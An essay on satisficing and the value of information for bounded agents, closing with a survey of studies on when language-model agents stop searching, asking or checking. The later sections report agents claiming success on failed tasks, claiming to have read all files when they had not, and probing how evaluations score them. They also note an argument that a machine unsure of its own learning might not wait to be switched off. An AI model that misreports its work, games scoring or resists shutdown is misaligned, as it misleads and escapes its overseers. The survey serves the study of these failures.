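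Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

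We can sometimes rank information without knowing an agent's goals. If one free test reveals everything another does and more, Good's theorem implies that the first is worth at least as much to every maximizer, because the extra information is also free. If two tests answer different questions, we need to know the agent's goals to say which is worth more.

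## Whether an agent with limited powers of thought can tell that its plan is good enough

A satisficer has to know which plans are good enough before it can choose among them. An ideal agent immediately sees everything that follows from its probabilities and utilities, so it knows the expected utility of every plan. A bounded agent has to work out the expected utilities, and may run out of time or make a mistake. Even with all the evidence it needs, it can overlook a good-enough plan or accept one that falls short, so further thought can help it as much as gathering more evidence.

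### The value of thinking

Suppose plan A pays 6 for sure, as before, and plan B pays 10 if a certain large number is prime and 0 if it isn't. An ideal agent already knows whether the number is prime. A bounded agent that considers the two answers equally likely is in the same position as the earlier agent that could run a perfect test of B, so doing the calculation is worth 2 to it, before we count the effort. It can take A without doing the calculation if its threshold is 5.5, but has to do the calculation if its threshold is 7.

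Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I means maximizing expected utility, and type II also counts the time and effort that thinking takes. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed a similar idea for computer programs. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the program's eventual choice, minus the utility lost to the delay. By this standard, the agent should find out whether the number is prime only if doing so reduces its utility by less than 2.

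In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model an agent that chooses an algorithm and loses utility for the time or memory the algorithm uses. In one of their examples, the agent has to say whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 if it passes. It might sensibly run a quick method that is usually right, and pass if the method takes too long. The agent doesn't know in advance how long a method will take or whether its answer will be correct, so it assigns probabilities to both. It considers some mathematical impossibilities, such as that a certain prime number is composite, because a limited reasoner can't rule them all out.

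A satisficer can sometimes meet its threshold without doing the arithmetic. If the threshold is $1, it can pass. Suppose instead that the threshold is $900 and the number is drawn at random from all those below 2⁴⁰. Fewer than 4 percent of these are prime, so saying "not prime" without looking at the number is worth about $925 on average. The agent then knows that its plan is good enough without knowing whether its answer is right.

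### Half the combination of a safe

Information can also be valuable because it saves work. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent would gain $1 million by learning a secret number between 1 and 1,000. The number is in a safe that opens with a combination of 40 binary digits, and the agent can learn the first 20. These digits reveal nothing about the secret number, so they have no value if value is calculated only from the agent's beliefs about that number. They would also be worthless to an agent that could try every combination instantly. But if the agent can try only one combination a second, knowing them cuts the longest possible search from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

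The ordinary theory gives the right answer about the safe if we count each attempt as an act, include the combination among the things the agent is unsure of, and say how many attempts the agent can make. The same approach doesn't work for mathematical hints. An ideal reasoner already knows the factors of a huge number, so telling it one of them gives it no information, but the same hint could save a bounded agent years of work.

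In a further example, Halpern and colleagues penalize the agent for each piece of evidence it reads, because absorbing evidence takes effort too. The agent reads until the penalty for the next piece would exceed the expected gain, and ignores the rest. The researchers use this to explain why first impressions matter so much, and how two people can see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

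Suppose that each report about a plan is right three times in four, and that two agents stop reading once they are 90 percent sure that the plan will work or 90 percent sure that it will fail. One starts out 75 percent sure that the plan will work, and the other 75 percent sure that it will fail. The first report is favourable and the next two are not. The optimist reaches 90 percent after the first report and stops. The pessimist falls to 50 percent, reads the other two, and ends up 90 percent sure that the plan will fail. Both updated correctly on what they read. If the optimist had read all three reports, it would have been only 50 percent sure that the plan would work.

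### The regress

If thinking has a cost, a bounded agent should ask whether more thinking is worth it, but answering that question takes thought as well. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the problem like this. An ideal agent picks the plan π with the highest utility U(π). An agent that counts the effort of evaluating plans, C(π), should instead pick the plan with the highest

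U′(π) = U(π) − C(π).

This is another maximization problem of the same form, and usually a harder one. Solving it also takes effort that the agent should subtract, which creates a further problem, and so on without end. Simon made a similar complaint about Stigler's buyer.

An agent can rely on a rough estimate of what more thought would gain. Russell and Wefald's programs estimate the gain from a single further computation, assuming they must act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation, but it can miss computations that are only useful together. In the earlier example, a single test that was right 55 times in 100 was worth nothing, so an agent that considered such tests one at a time would never run any, even though a great many of them with independent errors would together be worth nearly 2.

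Ortega and colleagues prefer to let something outside the agent interrupt it. The agent always has an answer ready and keeps improving it until time runs out. To an observer, it may seem to have weighed utility against effort, though it never tried to. This approach suits an agent that can't predict its deadline, but it gives an agent with unlimited time no reason to stop.

Designers can also settle the question in advance. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that uses recorded runs of a language model to learn when the model's reasoning so far already leads to the action it would choose after reasoning in full. The method accounts for the resources that further reasoning would use, so the model doesn't have to. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) leaves more to the agent, which gets estimates of the relevant probabilities and uses them to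 decide whether to explore further or act. Both approaches require work beforehand, but that work can be reused for many later decisions.

A fixed threshold ends the regress more simply. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent can tell whether a plan is good enough by looking at that plan alone, whereas knowing that it is the best requires comparing it with all the others. The length of the search therefore depends on the share of plans that meet the threshold, not on the total number of plans, as with Russo and Van Roy's arms.

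The agent still needs a threshold, and working out the best one would start the regress again, but a rough choice can do nearly as well. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) considers agents that try a new strategy in each period until one meets a fixed threshold, and then stick with it. An agent that is always satisfied, or never satisfied, earns only the average reward. The best threshold is above that average, and is higher when there is more time to search. With ten periods and normally distributed rewards, an agent with the best threshold earns about 0.79 standard deviations above the average per period. Any threshold between half and one standard deviation above the average gives at least 0.73, but a threshold two standard deviations above the average gives only about 0.23.

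All this assumes that the agent can tell exactly how good a plan is once it looks. If it can only estimate, it must also decide how carefully to check whether a plan passes, and the same question arises again. A satisficer can often answer it with less work than a maximizer. Suppose it estimates that a plan is worth 8 and is sure that the error is no more than 2. The plan is then worth at least 6, which is enough for a threshold of 5.5. A maximizer choosing between that plan and one it estimates at 8.1 may need much better estimates of both. But when a plan is close to the threshold, the satisficer has to use some fixed rule for how much to check, and trust that rule without checking it.

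### An agent that may misread what it sees

An agent can also reason badly after it has gathered information. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and Neth argues that few agents should be certain of this. People know that they commit fallacies and can suffer strokes, and he adds that AI agents can malfunction like any other physical system. An agent can have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly even if it always does.

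Neth gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased either way. She can watch the first toss for free, and whichever side comes up would then have a probability of 2/3 on the second. A cautious bet wins or loses $1, a reckless one wins $2 or loses $10, and she can also decline to bet. If she updates correctly, she will make the cautious bet, which is worth a third of a dollar. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will become overconfident and make the reckless bet, which loses $2 on average by her present lights. Watching the toss is therefore worth

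(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is below zero once ε is more than 1/7. She should then bet on nothing and not watch. (Neth supposes that overconfidence would make her 90 percent sure. At exactly 90 percent the two bets are equally good, so she would have to be slightly surer than that.)

He proves that any such doubt, however small, makes free information harmful in some possible choice, and that the doubt never makes information more valuable. Both results assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is really best. The first result doesn't mean that a slightly doubtful agent should usually refuse to look. If Ann thought she had only a 5 percent chance of becoming overconfident, she would still do better to watch.

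The same thing can happen with plans A and B. Return to the original example with its free, perfect test, and suppose the agent misreads the test with probability m and acts on what it thinks it saw. If it reads the test correctly, it expects 8. If it misreads it, it takes A when B would have paid 10, and B when B pays nothing, which averages 3. Looking is therefore worth

8(1 − m) + 3m = 8 − 5m.

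A maximizer can get 6 by taking A without running the test, so it should decline the test if m is more than 0.4. A satisficer with a threshold of 5.5 may still run the test as long as m is no more than 0.5.

| Chance of misreading | Worth of looking | Maximizer | Satisficer with a threshold of 5.5 | Satisficer with a threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 | Must look | May look | Must look |
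| 0.3 | 6.5 | Must look | May look | Has no good-enough policy |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | Must not look | May look | Has no good-enough policy |
| 0.6 | 5 | Must not look | Must not look | Has no good-enough policy |

Between 0.4 and 0.5, the satisficer may look even though a maximizer must not, just as it could run a test that wasn't worth running.

Misreading does this harm only because the agent forgets, once it has looked, that it may have misread the test. If it remembered, it would treat the test as one that is wrong with probability m. For m up to 0.4, it would act as the table shows. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it would take A whatever result it seemed to see, and still get 6. An agent that can count on remembering that it may misread should therefore not expect to do worse by looking.

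The satisficer with a threshold of 5.5 can see that A is good enough without looking at the test, so it doesn't need to know its own reliability. The satisficer with a threshold of 7 does, because its only good-enough policy depends on reading the test properly, but it needs to know only the average value of m. If m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, looking is worth 7.25, the same as if m were certainly 0.15.

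Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, applies his argument to a proposal for making AI safe. Under the proposal, a machine that is unsure what people want would let them switch it off, because it could learn something useful from their decision. The proposal assumes that information never has negative value. A machine that doubted its own ability to learn from people's decisions might not wait for them.

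### Searching for too long, or not long enough

Many AI systems now have to judge when they know enough. In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, and sees the result before choosing the next. Researchers have found that these agents often stop too early or too late.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents questions that took two facts to answer. In the main experiments, an agent could take up to eight actions and search ten paragraphs. Sometimes the search tool was broken and returned only irrelevant text. The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded recognized such results as useless at least 97 percent of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered no more than 7 percent of questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached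 this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

These agents could judge their evidence but rarely acted on the judgment. Telling them how many actions they had left made the smaller models answer at the deadline, and doubling that number made the answers come twice as late without improving them. Putting a stopping rule in the instructions only partly worked. With the broken tool, every model did better when the surrounding software enforced a limit set in advance, allowing the agent to do nothing but answer after five useless results in a row.

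Some of the same models also stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, that it could answer from memory. On questions where the tool would have started working after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55 percent of the time.

Training can make an agent search too much if it doesn't penalize searching. In *SAAS* (2026), researchers trained a search agent by rewarding only its final answers, and the share of its searches that were redundant rose to about half. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which the agent pays for each option it inspects. An untrained model paid 134 to inspect all 14 options and took one worth 93.29, for a loss of 40.71. After training, the model stopped after eight, paid 27 and took the same option, for a gain of 66.29. The trained model reasoned, much as the economists' searcher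 would, that another inspection was unlikely to find an option enough better to justify the price. This comparison covers only one pair of runs.

Other search agents stop too soon even after training. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. It also cites *CaRT* (2025) for the finding that models may decide when to stop based on something superficial, such as the number of turns so far, instead of looking for the decisive fact. *CaRT* treats every step of a medical diagnosis as a choice between continuing and answering.

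The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) look most like Simon's searcher. Each had to find a product that met some requirements, such as a price under $1,000, and was the best by some other measure. The hardest version had 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, bought the best product in 90 percent of runs when the shop displayed its goods neutrally. When the shop promoted other products, the model stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought something that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

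A satisficer could reasonably have bought any of those products, but the model's instructions were to find the best. Its success in the neutral shop also suggests that it wasn't just taking the first product that met the requirements. In a smaller shop, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored place near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The product hadn't changed, so a fixed standard for what was good enough can't explain why they started buying it.

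Agents can get stuck on one option in other settings too. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to either of two partners over 50 rounds. They tended to settle on one within the first few rounds and never reconsider, even when it was the worse partner. The agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to write its report as soon as it had a result it could defend. A separate control program sometimes made it keep searching, though in one case the further search only confirmed that it should keep its original method.

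*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite habit. When measurements were noisy, three of five models used too many of them to re-test candidates they already knew, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The three models re-tested less when the researchers gave them a list of new candidates, so their re-testing seems to have come from a lack of new ideas rather than from the doubt behind the endless checking that Bostrom described.

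### Asking and checking

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested whether models stop asking questions at the right time. Each problem left out some facts, and a model had enough information once only one answer fit the facts it had. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, often stopped before that point. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

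This standard is stricter than most satisficers need. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier set of medical cases in which one model chose the right answer 60 to 70 percent of the time from the incomplete facts it was first given. A satisficer that required only a 60 percent chance of success might have had no reason to ask anything. So a model that stops asking early may have misjudged how much it knows, or it may have a low threshold for success, and its answers alone don't show which.

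Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. In the office tasks of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52 percent of sessions and succeeded in 3 percent. Anthropic's Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11 percent.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether an agent can tell that its plan is good enough. The researchers followed ten agents through tasks on a computer's command line and separately tested whether each agent's first complete solution was correct. The agents checked their own solutions 99.5 percent of the time, but caught only 61 percent of the wrong ones. Only about 52 percent of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct.

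The figure is low partly because only about three in ten first solutions were right, judging by the averages that Luo and colleagues report. With so few right, even a check that catches most wrong solutions lets through nearly as many wrong ones as right ones. An agent that had to be 95 percent sure therefore couldn't stop just because its solution had passed. Checking was still useful, because the agents repaired about half the errors they caught, and their success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last.

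Agents also say they have finished when they haven't. In *DeployBench* (2026), where five models had to get research software running, the agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves, and in 60 of these they reported success. Some had run a real check, but they checked the wrong thing or used a lower standard than the task required. *RUIBench* (2026) gave coding agents control of a robot. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82 percent of the runs it failed, and OpenAI's Codex in 71 percent. They made most of these claims without looking again, although the failure was often visible.

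### Were any of these agents satisficing?

None of these experiments gave a language-model agent a fixed standard for a good-enough result and then tested whether it stopped on reaching it. Zhang and colleagues' rule of five useless results is for deciding when to give up on a tool, not when an answer is good enough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) came closest, but its standard was for how much work to do, not how good the result should be. Users asked 12 models to read every file in a collection. The agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of runs, and in four fifths of those runs they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

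*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* does give its agents a fixed level of reward to aim for, but they are simple programs that play slot machines, not language models. When the level is too high to reach, they never settle on one machine, as we would expect of a satisficer with no good-enough option.

An experiment on language-model agents, like one on any other searcher, would have to vary search costs to distinguish satisficers from maximizers that take those costs into account. It would also have to make the quality of each result obvious to the agent, or the experimenters couldn't tell a satisficer from an agent that had misjudged what it found.

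Maximizers and satisficers both have reason to find out how they are scored. A maximizer would use the information to raise its score as far as possible, and a satisficer would use it to check whether its score was already high enough. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. To tell whether these agents were maximizers or satisficers, we would need to know whether they would have stopped once their score was good enough.
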